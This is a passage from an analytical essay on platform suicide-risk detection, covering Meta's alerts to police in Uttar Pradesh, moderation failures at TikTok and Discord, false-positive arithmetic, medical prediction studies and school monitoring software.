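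The head of the centre told Srivastava in early 2026 that the police had reached people in time in every case so far. This seems to contradict the earlier statement, unless he meant only the cases in which officers found someone. If officers never found a person, the centre may not know whether that person survived.

### Two failures in Brazil

In February 2019, a 19-year-old man in the Brazilian city of Curitiba died by suicide during a TikTok livestream. The Intercept (2020) reconstructed TikTok's response from an internal timeline and interviews with a former ByteDance employee. TikTok confirmed only that it had removed content related to a suicide and alerted the local authorities.

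The man died at 3.23 pm, with about 280 people watching. Viewers left 497 comments and made 15 complaints, but the stream stayed up for more than an hour and a half. Nobody on the team in China responsible for monitoring live video saw it. Software briefly cut the stream because nothing in the picture was moving, but it later came back. The company found out at about 5 pm, when TikTok influencers warned a WhatsApp group that included some of its employees.

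Staff asked for the man's account to be deleted at 5.13 pm and started on a press statement. They did not tell the police until 7.56 pm, nearly three hours after learning of the death.

An earlier call could not have saved him, because he was dead before anyone at the company knew. The complaints might have made a difference if any came in before 3.23 pm, but their timing is not public. The three-hour delay is still alarming, because the same staff would have handled the case if he had been alive. For three hours, nobody there decided to put the call to the police ahead of the press statement.

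In July 2026 a case on Discord went wrong at an earlier stage. Police in Brazil say that members of an online group pushed a 13-year-old girl to harm herself and then to take her own life during a livestream. Discord's software treats a case as dangerous if it scores 0.95 or higher. This stream initially scored 0.12, according to a company document described by Dias (2026) in *Brazil Suspends Discord's Livestreams in First Enforcement Test of Child Protection Law*. Jornal de Brasília's *Discord admite que havia indícios de risco no caso de morte* (2026) reports that Discord told Brazil's justice ministry that there had been signs of risk but that its internal alert had not gone off.

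Accounts of what happened next conflict. Dias reports that Discord took two hours to remove the livestream. But Discord says it shut down the server (the group's space on the platform) before the death could be streamed there, according to The Star's *Brazil suspends Discord livestreaming after teenager’s death* (2026). Discord's vice-president for safety has still said that the company was not fast enough, as reported in Jornal de Brasília's *'Não fomos rápidos o suficiente', diz vice-presidente de Segurança do Discord* (2026).

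Discord has said it is reassessing its detection results, but warned that a lower threshold could produce more false positives. Even a threshold of 0.5 would have missed this stream, which scored 0.12, and one low enough to catch it would probably have flagged too many harmless streams for reviewers to handle. The software needed better evidence, because the organisers had disguised the stream with misleading names and messages. User reports are a poor safeguard when viewers are urging the victim on, yet Brazil's data protection authority found that Discord depended heavily on them because it had no real-time access to what livestreams showed (Connor, 2026, *Brazil orders Discord to halt livestreaming after teen death*).

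### Who staffs the queue

Rosen wrote in 2017 that thousands of people around the world reviewed reports for Facebook, with teams working day and night. CBS News reported that the company was hiring 3,000 people to monitor live video. Neither Rosen nor Meta's current page says how many reviewers specialise in suicide and self-harm, how long they train or what hours they work. According to Rappler, the leaked documents suggested that ordinary moderators felt overwhelmed by the amount of material, which is worrying because people depend on them to notice one serious post among hundreds.

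Dias notes that Discord laid off 170 workers in early 2024, including some who worked on trust and safety. It later added people to handle appeals. Companies including Meta are giving more moderation work to software.

In the second half of 2024, Snap took 761 enforcement actions on self-harm and suicide after automated detection. In the same half of 2025 it took 14,586, about 19 times as many, yet the typical time from detection to action was nine minutes in both periods. Snap may have added staff, or software may be making more of the decisions. The company says its automated tools enforce the rules directly in some cases, and it credits automation and better prioritisation for faster handling of user reports. It does not say how many self-harm cases a person reviewed.

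Between May and July 2026, a bug led Discord to ban more than 8,000 accounts after its software mistook harmless images, such as spreadsheets and chessboards, for harmful content. No person reviewed the bans first, according to OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents. The bans had nothing to do with suicide, and Discord is restoring the accounts, but it could not undo mistaken police visits in the same way.

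Good software could clear obvious song lyrics and homework complaints, leaving reviewers more time for other cases, provided that people regularly checked a sample of what it cleared. Deciding who needs a police visit is less safe to automate because it depends on judging how serious the risk is. The system that Hu and colleagues tested did this much less reliably than it spotted suicidal content.

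Cutting general moderators could also weaken suicide prevention in a way that figures for the specialist team would not show. A moderator checking a report of bullying may notice that the victim sounds suicidal and pass the case on, but software that looks only for bullying would miss the risk.

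## The case for detecting risk and sending help

People who defend Meta's system accept that it makes mistakes but argue that it reaches people in danger whom nobody else would have reached in time. Police in Uttar Pradesh have described cases that seem to fit this argument. On the evening of 24 November 2026, a 19-year-old in Ghaziabad posted on Instagram about ending his life. Meta alerted the state police at 8.12 pm, and local officers reached his home within eight minutes. They found him unconscious and injured and took him to hospital, and he survived, according to Andhrajyothy (2026), a Telugu-language news outlet.

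### Warnings that nobody reports

To report a post, a friend has to see it, take it seriously and know what to do. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* (2020) that software had detected more than 80% of the US accounts that the company escalated to local organisations and emergency services between August and October that year. This suggests that reporting by friends often fails. Without the software, the company would have learned about most of these people later or not at all.

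Mosseri's figure includes posts that friends might have reported later, some of them perhaps an hour after the software flagged them. The share that the company would have missed completely must therefore be lower, perhaps much lower. But an hour's delay would have been very dangerous for the young man in Ghaziabad.

Families, like the one in Firozabad, often know less than the platform does. Helplines also miss people at risk because they wait for calls. Satu Raappana-Jokinen, who manages online crisis services at the Finnish Association for Mental Health, says on Meta's page that people in crisis often lack the strength or courage to seek help, and may not realise they need it.

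Soon after Facebook extended its detection tool beyond the United States, the suicide prevention specialist Daniel Reidenberg told Samantha Grasso of the Daily Dot that people should commend companies for trying to help someone whose post might otherwise go unnoticed (*Facebook’s AI suicide prevention tool raises concerns for people with mental illness*). He accepted that concerns about false positives, and about how first responders might treat people with disabilities or mental illness, were valid. But he pointed out that the United States had not lowered its suicide rate in 50 or 60 years, even with new treatments and psychological assessments.

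That record is a good reason to try something new, but it is not evidence that this approach works. Reidenberg also said that Facebook does not control what the police do once they arrive. That is true, but Facebook decides whether to call them, and it should consider what they are likely to do. Reidenberg knows the system well, partly because he had been advising Facebook and other technology companies for about ten years.

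### Acting while the crisis lasts

The argument for responding quickly is that many suicidal crises are short. Someone who gets through the worst few hours may never make an attempt, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. Interrupting a crisis at the right moment may therefore save decades of life.

Many of the cases that police describe in Uttar Pradesh fit this pattern. Devendra Kumar Awasthi, the officer who searched for the 19-year-old in Unnao, told Srivastava that most of the cases he sees are about relationships. The young man in Ghaziabad had become distressed after a girlfriend distanced herself. NDTV's *How Meta Helped UP Cops Save Student In 16 Minutes* (2025) describes a 20-year-old student in Bareilly who had fallen out with a man she met on Instagram. He had blocked her number. Police reached her within 16 minutes of an alert in August 2025 and gave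 her first aid. The Tribune's *UP cops prevent suicide in 8 minutes after Meta alert* (2026) describes a 25-year-old in Meerut whose relationship had ended. Officers found him in critical condition, and he improved in hospital.

The pain of a break-up usually fades, but other causes of distress last longer. The man in Firozabad collected repayments for a company that made small loans, a job he still had the next morning. He had become depressed because borrowers had stopped paying and he felt responsible for the money.

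Most alerts in Uttar Pradesh arrive late at night, which the head of the police social media centre attributes to people feeling most alone then. Families are also asleep at that hour, and few services other than the police can send someone. India has fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people, so without a police officer there may be nobody to respond. Samir Parikh, a psychiatrist who has worked with Meta, told Srivastava that police, teachers and community health workers can all give what he calls psychological first aid, by listening without judging and putting the person in touch with help. He stressed that this is not therapy, and that people who need expert care must then be able to get it.

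The police are proud of this work. In IANS's *Teen's life saved in 12 minutes*, one officer calls a rescue "a significant achievement for us" and urges young people to see their parents as their strongest support. Officers often try to involve parents during the visit. In Firozabad, the officer asked the parents not to scold their son and to stay close to him. Meta argues that contact with people who care helps to prevent suicide. A police officer is a stranger, so much of a visit's benefit may come from telling the family.

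Some people would object that a person's death is their own business. A common reply is that people in a suicidal crisis often partly want to live, and that posting about it can be a way of asking for help. A short visit can support that wish and leave them free to make their own decisions afterwards. This reply is convincing if the visit is an hour's conversation at home, but much less so if it ends with police detaining the person.

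Halsband (2022) appeals to beneficence, the principle that one should do good for others, and argues that public and private institutions can act on it by working together on suicide prevention. Uttar Pradesh has an arrangement of this kind, in which Meta alerts the police to posts they would not otherwise have seen, and the police can visit the person, which Meta cannot do.

### How Facebook staff weighed the competing values

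Gomes de Andrade, Pawson and three colleagues, a group that included engineers and researchers who had worked on the system, set out Facebook's ethical reasoning in a philosophy journal paper, *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They argue that Facebook is in a unique position to help because people's friendships are already on the site. They divide the company's work into four stages: understanding the problem, responding to users' reports, putting those reports in order of urgency, and finding posts that nobody has reported.

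Gomes de Andrade and colleagues present the ethics as a series of product decisions that each had to balance competing values and interests. Instagram faced such a decision later, in 2021, over posts that touch on suicide or depression without breaking its rules. Removing them would stop people from talking about how they felt and friends from reaching out, but recommending them could upset or harm strangers. Instagram left the posts up and tried to keep them out of its recommendations.

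Doing nothing can also cause harm, and Mosseri's account of Europe gives an example. From November 2020, the company's software could hide posts about suicide in the European Union and the UK, and could delete a post if it was very confident that the post broke the rules. But it could not send posts to human reviewers, because talks with governments and regulators were unresolved. A post could be deleted without anyone at the company asking whether its author needed help. Whatever the merits of the regulators' concerns, this was a strange compromise, because the software still scanned people's posts but could not get them any help. The UK restriction ended in April 2022, after talks with the health department and the data protection regulator.

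Defenders of the system also think that missing an emergency, which may end in a death, is much worse than a false alarm, which may frighten a family for an hour. Officers in Uttar Pradesh told Srivastava that false alarms are draining and use up resources, but that they have to treat every alert as real. The defenders' reasoning can justify many false alarms, but how many depends on how often a visit prevents a death, which the published counts do not measure.

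### What Meta has counted

The company has published four main figures over the years, and they count different things.

| Period | Reported figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| First month, late 2017 | More than 100 | Cases found by software in which Facebook contacted emergency responders |
| First year, to late 2018 | About 3,500 | The same |
| August to October 2020 | More than 80% | Software's share of US accounts escalated to local organisations and emergency services |
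| 2025 | More than 19,000 | Referrals to emergency services worldwide, with no breakdown by how Meta found them |

The first-year figure is hard to reconcile with the total of over 1,000 that Card gave in September 2018, about two months before Antigone Davis gave WHYY the figure of 3,500. Card may have used an old number, or the company may have counted in two different ways.

If software found 80% of the 2025 cases, as it did in the United States in 2020, it found about 15,200, more than four times as many as in the first year. The true share could be quite different, since Meta operates in many countries and its software may have changed since 2020.

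Davis offered the early growth as a sign of "how well the technology is working and rapidly improving", but referrals could also have risen because the company extended detection to more countries, more people were in distress, or staff started calling the police in less serious cases. None of the four figures includes what responders found when they arrived.

### What the police in Uttar Pradesh have counted

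The Uttar Pradesh police go further than Meta by publishing a running total of people "saved" since 1 January 2023. The news reports below give this total at six different dates. One of these reports is *From alerts to action* (2025), from the local news site Knocksense.

| Up to | People "saved" | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2024 | 457 | Greater Kashmir |
| June 2025 | 1,024 | Knocksense |
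| 25 August 2025 | 1,315 | NDTV |
| November 2025 | 1,597 | Srivastava |
| 31 May 2026 | 3,011 | The Tribune |
| 10 November 2026 | 4,237 | Andhrajyothy |

The count has grown much faster in recent years. It rose by about 26 a month until June 2024, 60 a month from then until August 2025, 185 a month until May 2026 and 230 a month until November 2026. None of these reports explains the increase.

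Better tracing can explain only a small part of the rise in the number of people saved. In the first period the police received nearly 740 alerts, so even if they had found everyone, the total would have been about 1.6 times as high. The monthly rate has since risen almost ninefold. Most of the growth must come from Meta sending more alerts or from the police counting people as saved more readily. Meta could be sending more alerts because its software has become better at recognising despair in Hindi, or because it now passes on weaker cases. Recent alert figures would at least show how much of the rise comes from Meta, but the latest reports give only the number saved.

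In the first period, the police also seem to have counted everyone they reached as a life saved, including any who turned out to be safe. The only cases they did not count were those in which officers could not reach the person. If they still count this way, the student in Kanpur Dehat who said that she had posted for views could be one of the lives saved.

Knocksense's figures make the definition even less clear. The site reports about 1,200 alerts and 1,024 lives saved, but only 840 cases "requiring action", which would mean that 184 of the people saved needed no action. The figures also conflict with the earlier statement, because together they imply that between June 2024 and June 2025 the number of people saved rose by 567 while the number of alerts rose by only about 460. Perhaps the site garbled the figures or combined totals from different dates. It also mentions a 92% success rate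 without explaining what counts as a success.

National statistics cannot yet show whether these rescues reduce suicide deaths. India's National Crime Records Bureau recorded 170,746 suicides in 2024, according to Ramamurthy's *Suicide Trends in India* (2026). At their latest pace, the Uttar Pradesh police would count about 2,700 people saved in a year, or 1.6% of that total. Even if all of them would otherwise have died, a change of this size could easily be lost in normal year-to-year variation. It should be easier to see in the state's own figures, but the 2024 data came out only in May 2026, and about three-quarters of the reported rescues happened after June 2025.

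### From a visit to a life saved

To get from the number of visits to the number of lives saved, one has to know what would have happened without the visits. Take 1,000 invented visits:

- 600 of the people are in serious distress, and the rest are joking, quoting a song or already feeling better.
- 100 of the 600 would have attempted suicide soon afterwards if nobody had come.
- 10 of those 100 would have died, since most attempts are not fatal.
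- The visits prevent half of these deaths, because officers sometimes arrive too late and some people try again.

In this example the police save five lives, but a force that counts everyone it reaches would report saving 1,000. The real number of lives saved could be much higher or lower than five. Many people would think it reasonable to make 200 visits to save one life, so even five lives would be a strong argument for the visits, as long as the other 995 did little harm.

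The cases in Ghaziabad and Meerut are better evidence than the totals because both men had already harmed themselves when officers arrived, so nobody has to guess whether they would have made an attempt. Someone else might still have found them in time. In Meerut, relatives helped the police take the man to hospital, so they may have been close enough to discover him themselves. A doctor who knew his condition could estimate how much difference an hour's delay would have made. If the police published such estimates for everyone they found injured, they would have a smaller but far more believable count of lives saved.

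The totals also leave out what happens later. Someone who survives one night and dies two months later would still be counted unless the police corrected the total. "The police can rescue once," the head of the social media centre told Srivastava, and asked what happens if the person tries again a month later. In Rae Bareli, officers checked on a 21-year-old woman the next day and kept a quiet watch on her afterwards. Knocksense quotes a senior officer as saying that the police work with charities on long-term counselling, but in early 2026 a plan to bring in telephone counsellors with UNICEF was still under discussion.

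### How a study could measure the effect

Meta says on its suicide prevention page that wellness checks "have saved lives", but it cites no study there that tracked later suicide attempts or deaths among the people referred. Individual cases make it very likely that the checks have saved some lives, but a study would be needed to find out how many, and whether another kind of help would have saved more.

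The simplest place to start would be with the roughly 280 people whom the Uttar Pradesh police could not reach by June 2024, who can be compared with the 457 whom the police did reach. The police may not know who the unreached people are, but Meta can see whether their accounts became active again. A person who posts a week later is almost certainly alive. If nearly all of them became active again, most were probably not about to die, and the same may be true of many of the people whom the police reached. The comparison is imperfect, because a switched-off phone could be a sign of danger, and some people might leave Instagram out of embarrassment after a police visit. Still, the check would take little work, and Meta could do it without giving anyone's name to a researcher.

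A randomised trial would give a clearer answer. It could use borderline cases in which two reviewers disagree about calling the police, since it would be wrong to leave half of the people in obvious danger without help. Researchers would randomly assign each person to a police visit or an immediate call from a trained crisis counsellor, then follow both groups for a year through hospital and death records. The police would still go to every clear emergency.

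Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that with one kind of help, 10% of people attempt suicide within the year and 1% die, and that the other kind cuts both figures by a fifth. Researchers would need about 3,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in attempts at the usual 5% significance level, and about 35,000 in each for the same chance of detecting the difference in deaths. The 70,000 people needed to compare deaths are more than Meta would refer in three and a half years at its 2025 rate, and only some of those referrals would be borderline. Attempts are therefore the more practical outcome to measure. Because the trial would compare two kinds of help, it could not show how either compares with doing nothing.

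The change in the UK in April 2022 allows a comparison with something closer to doing nothing. Researchers could compare the trend in young people's hospital admissions for self-harm before and after that date with the trend in EU countries where software still could not send posts to reviewers. This method would also pick up effects on people whom nobody visits. Grasso spoke to Thea, a 25-year-old who had posted that she felt like dying and received a message about helplines within 20 minutes. She said afterwards that she was not sure she could go on sharing such feelings on Facebook. If many people reacted like her, detection could stop friends from seeing the warnings it is meant to catch, and a study that followed only people who received visits would miss this. However, a few hundred or even a few thousand referrals might barely change national admission figures, so finding no change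 would not prove that the referrals had failed.

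## The case for testing it as a medical screening tool

Before a US hospital can study software that predicts suicide, an institutional review board has to approve the research as ethical and safe for participants. Facebook needed no such approval to start scoring posts in 2017, and US regulators paid little attention to whether the scores were accurate. In 2019, Mason Marks argued that a company looking for a health risk in its users should have to meet medical standards. The biostatistician Ian Barnett and the psychiatrist John Torous separately made the same argument that year.

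### Two sets of rules for similar software

*Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction* (Marks, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of software. Medical suicide prediction uses patients' records. The US privacy law HIPAA protects those records, federal research rules protect the patients, and researchers publish their methods in journals. Social suicide prediction uses what people post, buy or do online, and almost none of these rules apply to it. Hospitals mostly limited their tools to research because the tools still made many mistakes, while Facebook was already using its own to send police to people's homes.

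Facebook had an internal ethics board, but the company chose which projects to show it. Marks wants independent boards to approve such research and independent data monitoring committees to watch programmes that are already running. In a drug trial, such a committee reviews results as they come in and can recommend stopping early if patients are being harmed. Marks has also suggested that the US Food and Drug Administration could regulate the software as a medical device, according to *Scholar Urges FDA Oversight Of Commercial Suicide Prediction Technologies*, a summary of an article Marks wrote for the Washington Post.

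Barnett and Torous, in *Ethics, transparency, and public health at the intersection of innovation* (2019), describe a tension in healthcare between evidence-based care and fast-moving research. According to CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns*, they praised Facebook's goal but wanted the company to follow the standards of clinical research, including outside expert review and informed consent. They also thought a public health department might be better suited to the work than a company that answers to shareholders. New Atlas' *Facebook's suicide prevention algorithm raises ethical concerns* quotes them asking what would happen if Google offered a similar service based on people's searches, or Amazon based on their purchases.

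In *Legal, ethical, and wider implications of suicide risk detection systems*, Celedonia, Corrales Compagnucci and colleagues (2021) also want an ethics review before a platform collects sensitive data. They compare Facebook with a teacher who must report signs of child abuse, and argue that the company goes further by acting like a mental health care provider. This seems overstated, because Facebook passes its most serious cases to someone else, much as the teacher does. The bigger difference is that Facebook searches the posts of people nobody was worried about, while a teacher reports what they happen to notice.

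Marks disagrees with Barnett and Torous about the remedy. Barnett and Torous suggested giving each user a personal model, trained on that user's own posts, because Facebook's software applied the same general pattern to everyone. A personal model might learn that one student threatens to die before every exam. Marks replies in *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (The Regulatory Review, 2019) that this would mean keeping a permanent mental health profile of every user. He adds that it would not help with people who attempt suicide on impulse and have no history for the model to learn from. He would limit monitoring to a few situations, such as livestreamed attempts.

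Marks also calls Facebook's approach "inherently inaccurate" because the company trained its software without knowing who later attempted suicide. But without that information, nobody knows how accurate the software is, and it could be quite good. Finding out would probably require matching some accounts to medical records, which is awkward for critics who want Facebook to know less about its users' health.

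### Whether scoring a post means screening a person

Meta replies that its software identifies content and does not assess people. In the note it added to its engineering article in 2021, Facebook described the algorithms as "not intended to diagnose or treat any mental health or other condition". Two years earlier, the company had told reporters that the software did not measure anyone's overall suicide risk and that finding such posts did not amount to collecting health data. It also said that it scored content rather than users, and that it deleted scores too low to act on within 30 days.

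This fairly describes the score itself. The 2018 software compared a post and its comments with earlier posts and comments, and did not use the writer's medical records. The description stops being accurate once staff decide to call the police because, as Marks points out, Facebook must then connect the score to a user so that officers can find them. Meta's staff also review reports for "imminent risk of self-harm", which is a judgement about the writer.

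According to The New York Times' *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018), Facebook warned police in Ohio about a woman who had posted that she intended to end her life when she got home. She told the officer that she had no suicidal thoughts. He still thought she might harm herself, told her that she had to go to hospital voluntarily or in custody, and drove her there for a psychiatric evaluation. New Atlas treats the case as a clear error, although her denial does not settle whether she was in danger. Whether or not she was, the flagged post led to a medical examination that she had not asked for.

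Medical screening tests identify people who may need a closer look, but do not diagnose them. A mammogram picks out women who may need a biopsy, and the biopsy shows whether they have cancer. Meta's system works the same way: software checks everyone, and reviewers look more closely at the few people it flags. The company can truthfully say that its software does not diagnose anyone and still be running a screening programme. David Magnus, a bioethicist at Stanford, told reporters that it was "really weird" to run what was essentially public health screening through companies outside medical regulation.

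James Toomey, a legal scholar who once worked for Cornell University's police, makes a better argument for Facebook. In *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don’t Let the Perfect be the Enemy*, he says that finding people in immediate danger is emergency work, not medicine. Friends and neighbours call the police about such people every day, and nobody expects them to obey health privacy law. They also miss people and raise false alarms, so software could be an improvement without being much better.

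Toomey is probably right that hospital privacy rules fit this work badly. But Meta could test his comparison with friends and neighbours by checking what responders find after software flags against what they find after friends' reports. Facebook's own comparison of the two, in 2017, relied on its reviewers' decisions. The software also adds to friends' calls instead of replacing them, so the extra visits have to be worthwhile in themselves. Toomey, too, would like data based on actual suicides, but he would not hold up the programme while waiting for it.

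### What the base rate does to a good test

In 2017 the psychiatrist John Luo told Psychiatric News that Facebook's algorithm would produce false positives however good it was. An illustrative calculation shows how many there could be, using rates that are all invented because Meta publishes none.

Of 1,000,000 posts, 100 come from people in imminent danger. The software has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, so it flags 80 of the 100 urgent posts and 9,999 of the 999,900 others. Its precision is 80 out of 10,079, meaning that about 0.8% of the flagged posts are urgent.

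Reviewers then read everything the software has flagged. If they forward 90% of the true cases and 2% of the false ones, 72 true cases and about 200 false ones remain, so precision rises to about 26%.

Review therefore removes about 9,800 false alarms. It also misses eight people the software had found, on top of the 20 the software had missed, so the whole system catches 72 of the 100. At one minute per post, the reading takes 168 hours. Only one flagged post in 126 is urgent, so reviewers may start to dismiss posts too quickly. The 2% error rate may also be optimistic, because the software has already cleared the obviously harmless posts and left reviewers with the harmless ones that look most like emergencies.

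The next table keeps all the error rates the same and changes only the base rate.

| Urgent posts per million | Software flags: urgent / harmless | Precision before review | Passed on: urgent / harmless | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 / 10,000 | 0.08% | 7 / 200 | 3% |
| 100 | 80 / 9,999 | 0.8% | 72 / 200 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 800 / 9,990 | 7% | 720 / 200 | 78% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because nearly all posts are harmless in every row.

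Doctors often do this calculation with a likelihood ratio, which is the share of true cases that test positive divided by the share of non-cases that do. The ratio is 80% divided by 1%, or 80, for the software and 90% divided by 2%, or 45, for the reviewers. Multiplying the odds before a test by its likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. The odds that a random post is urgent are 1 to 9,999. The two steps multiply those odds by 80 × 45 = 3,600, which gives 3,600 to 9,999, or a probability of about 26%.

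Nobody outside the companies knows which row is most accurate. Marks cites a US government estimate that 1.4 million adults attempted suicide in 2015. That is about 3,800 people each day, or roughly 15 in every million adults, and many of them would have posted nothing about it beforehand. But the count should also include people in imminent danger who don't make an attempt. The first row looks at least as realistic as the second.

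However, the false-positive rate on a large platform must be well below 1%. If people wrote a billion posts a day, a rate of 1% would produce about ten million mistaken flags a day. Facebook had about 15,000 moderators when Marks was writing. Even if they had done nothing else, each would have had to read more than 660 flagged posts a day. With a rate of 0.1% and 100 urgent posts per million, 78% of the posts still flagged after review would be urgent. But if the platform raised the flagging threshold to reach that rate, the software would miss more people at risk.

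Meta's referrals in 2025 concerned about 5,000 people in imminent danger if the share was 26%, or nearly 15,000 if it was 78%. The company has not published anything that would help show which estimate is closer.

The precision a system needs depends on what happens after a flag. Marks discusses an analogy by the researcher Greg Simon, who compares false positives in suicide prediction to a car's blind-spot warning that goes off when the lane is clear. The driver waits a moment and loses almost nothing. Marks accepts the analogy for gentle responses, such as a referral to counselling, but not for police visits or forced treatment. In the example, showing a helpline number to everyone the software flags would reach 80 people in danger, eight more than the police would hear about, without waiting for a reviewer. The other 9,999 people would see a message they did not need, which would be a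 mild nuisance for most of them, while the same number of needless police visits would be intolerable.

### Studies that checked predictions against real outcomes

The best evidence on predicting suicidal behaviour comes from medicine. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies containing 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. Most of the models used health records, insurance claims or national registers. The review counted only suicides and hospital-treated self-harm, and excluded studies that measured only suicidal thoughts.

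Cohort studies follow a group of people and record what happens to them. They gave these combined results:

| Outcome predicted | Recall | Share of other people correctly cleared | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Hospital-treated self-harm | 46% | 95% | 17% |

So the models put more than half of the people who died by suicide in the low-risk group. Of every 100 people they put in the high-risk group, about 94 did not die by suicide during the follow-up. Spittal and colleagues conclude that such models do no better than the older questionnaires and are not accurate enough to screen patients or decide who gets treatment.

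Some individual studies look much better than this, often because of their design. A case-control study compares people known to have harmed themselves with people who have not. In these studies, the models' average recall for self-harm was 82%, nearly twice the cohort figure. Researchers choose how many cases to include, which can make self-harm look far more common than it is.

One of the studies that Marks cites as a sign of AI's promise has this problem. Colin Walsh and colleagues used the records of 5,167 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 63% of whom had attempted suicide. According to Spittal and colleagues, the model's precision was 80%. With the same error rates, its precision would have been about 1% if only one patient in 200 had attempted suicide.

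Spittal and colleagues also calculated how precise a typical model would be in the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year. The middle row of the illustrative table uses the same base rate. The models in the review had average likelihood ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. Even with a ratio of 10, precision would be only 0.1%. The invented software above has a ratio of 80, so the example was generous by the standards of medical prediction.

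Meta's software has an easier task than a hospital model in one respect. A hospital model might have to predict what a patient will do over the next year from an old diagnosis and a list of prescriptions, while Meta's reviewers may be reading a post written ten minutes ago about what someone plans to do tonight. A direct statement of intent should be much stronger evidence than a medical history, so a platform could well do better than the hospitals. Toomey's view of this as emergency work also makes more sense for a post about tonight than for a forecast about next year.

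But a shorter period also makes the outcome rarer. Of people leaving a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% harm themselves within a year but only 2.1% within four weeks. A test with a likelihood ratio of 20 would have a precision of 58% over the year and 30% over the four weeks. Meta is interested in the next few hours, for which the base rate is far lower.

The review also compared the medical models with 12 accepted principles for screening programmes. The models met one, because researchers understand how common suicide and self-harm are, and partly met another, because there is some agreement on what to do after a positive result. They fell short on the rest, including acceptable accuracy, benefits that outweigh the harms, and regular evaluation against clear goals. Meta's programme would probably struggle with the same ones. Police visits may also make it harder for Meta than for a hospital to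 get agreement on what to do after a positive result.

Spittal and colleagues recommend assessing the needs of every patient treated for self-harm and offering them all proven follow-up care, without first sorting them by predicted risk. A platform could similarly offer a counsellor's help to anyone who writes about suicidal thoughts. But it could not send the police to everyone, so it would still need a way to choose whom to send them to.

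A prediction programme can also collect evidence while it runs. The US Department of Veterans Affairs scans veterans' medical records and offers appointments and other services to those at high risk. The New York Times reported preliminary results showing fewer deaths overall among veterans in the programme than among those outside it. This comparison measures deaths, but it is weak evidence of a benefit because people who accept appointments may be healthier or better supported than those who do not.

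Studies of social media have rarely gone this far. Some have compared people's posts with their answers to clinical questionnaires, but these studies have the weaknesses that García-Martínez and colleagues found. Other researchers have looked at depression instead. *AI-Enabled Depression Prediction Using Social Media* (Eichstaedt, 2021) discusses using posts to screen for it, and what would follow if the law then treated those posts as protected health information. Results for depression would not carry over directly to suicide risk because, as Marks notes, most people with depression never attempt suicide.

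### Why agreement with reviewers is weaker evidence

Because Facebook trained its classifier on reviewers' decisions, Marks argues that it may simply be predicting what users and moderators perceive as suicide risk.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts by different people, reviewers label 100 as urgent, and 20 of those 100 writers attempt suicide within a month. Ten of the other 900 writers also attempt suicide in that time. A classifier that matched every reviewer's label would get a perfect F1 score of 1 against those labels, but as a predictor of suicide attempts it would have a precision of 20% and a recall of 67%.

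Software that detected suicidal thoughts perfectly would still predict attempts poorly. In the US estimate that Marks cites, 9.8 million adults seriously considered suicide in 2015 and 1.4 million attempted it. If software had flagged exactly those 9.8 million people, about 14% of them would have made an attempt that year. Many of the others would still have wanted help, so whether the software was right to flag them depends on the purpose of the flag. It would have justified offering them a counsellor, but in most cases not sending the police.

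Attempts are also an imperfect measure. If officers arrive in time and the person recovers and makes no later attempt, a simple count would record the flag as a false positive, so effective visits would make the software look less accurate. Researchers could avoid this by having a clinician interview a sample of consenting people soon after the flag and ask whether they had a plan when they posted, though some would hide the truth.

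Recall is even harder to measure, because nobody looks at the posts that the software doesn't flag. In the illustrative example, the 20 urgent posts it misses are scattered among almost 990,000 others, so staff who read 10,000 of these at random would most likely find none. It would be easier for Meta to take all the posts that friends reported and reviewers judged to be urgent, and count how many the software would have flagged without the report. This would probably overestimate recall, since people with attentive friends also get the worried comments that the software relies on. It would still be far better than having no estimate, and Meta should already have most of the data.

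### What schools have found

School monitoring provides rare evidence of how often a system already in use raises false alarms. Companies such as Gaggle and GoGuardian sell US schools software that scans pupils' school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence and other problems. The companies do not publish their false-alarm rates, so outsiders can see them only when a school district keeps its own records.

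The Associated Press analyzed data from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, that it had obtained through a public records request (Fortune, 2025). Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. More than 200 of these false alarms came from homework. In one case, the school called photography students to the principal's office because Gaggle's software had supposedly detected nudity.

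Officials thought roughly a third of the alerts were about something that mattered. The district's older system, a simple keyword filter, did worse. The Lawrence Journal-World reported in 2023 that the filter had made 546,572 detections since Gaggle's launch there, most of them false because it could not account for context. Some of Gaggle's less urgent alerts came from college application essays in which students described their struggles.

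Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that in another district, in Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of enrolment, were the subject of a Gaggle alert in the year to October 2024. At the district's arts school, about one in four were. One pupil there had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. The school's higher rate seems more likely to come from young artists writing more about dark subjects, though they may be more troubled than other teenagers.

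These figures cannot substitute for Meta's. They cover every kind of alert, not only suicide, and school officials judged which alerts were a "nonissue" and may have been wrong in either direction. The figures also don't show how many pupils in danger the software missed.

Schools also have advantages over Meta. Staff know who the pupil is and can usually talk to them the same day, so a false alarm may lead to nothing worse than an awkward conversation. Chele Pierce, a counsellor in the Vancouver district, welcomes the chance to meet students she might not otherwise have met, whereas few people would welcome a police officer at their door at midnight. School staff can also check and record whether an alert was justified. People outside the Lawrence district know about the false alarms there only because staff recorded them. Students there have since sued the district over the scanning, according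 to the Lawrence Journal-World.

The police could keep a similar record of Meta's alerts. If officers in Uttar Pradesh sorted each visit into a few categories, such as already injured, in distress, or fine, the force could publish monthly totals without identifying anyone. Like a school principal's judgements, these would be impressions rather than clinical findings.

### What Meta does not publish

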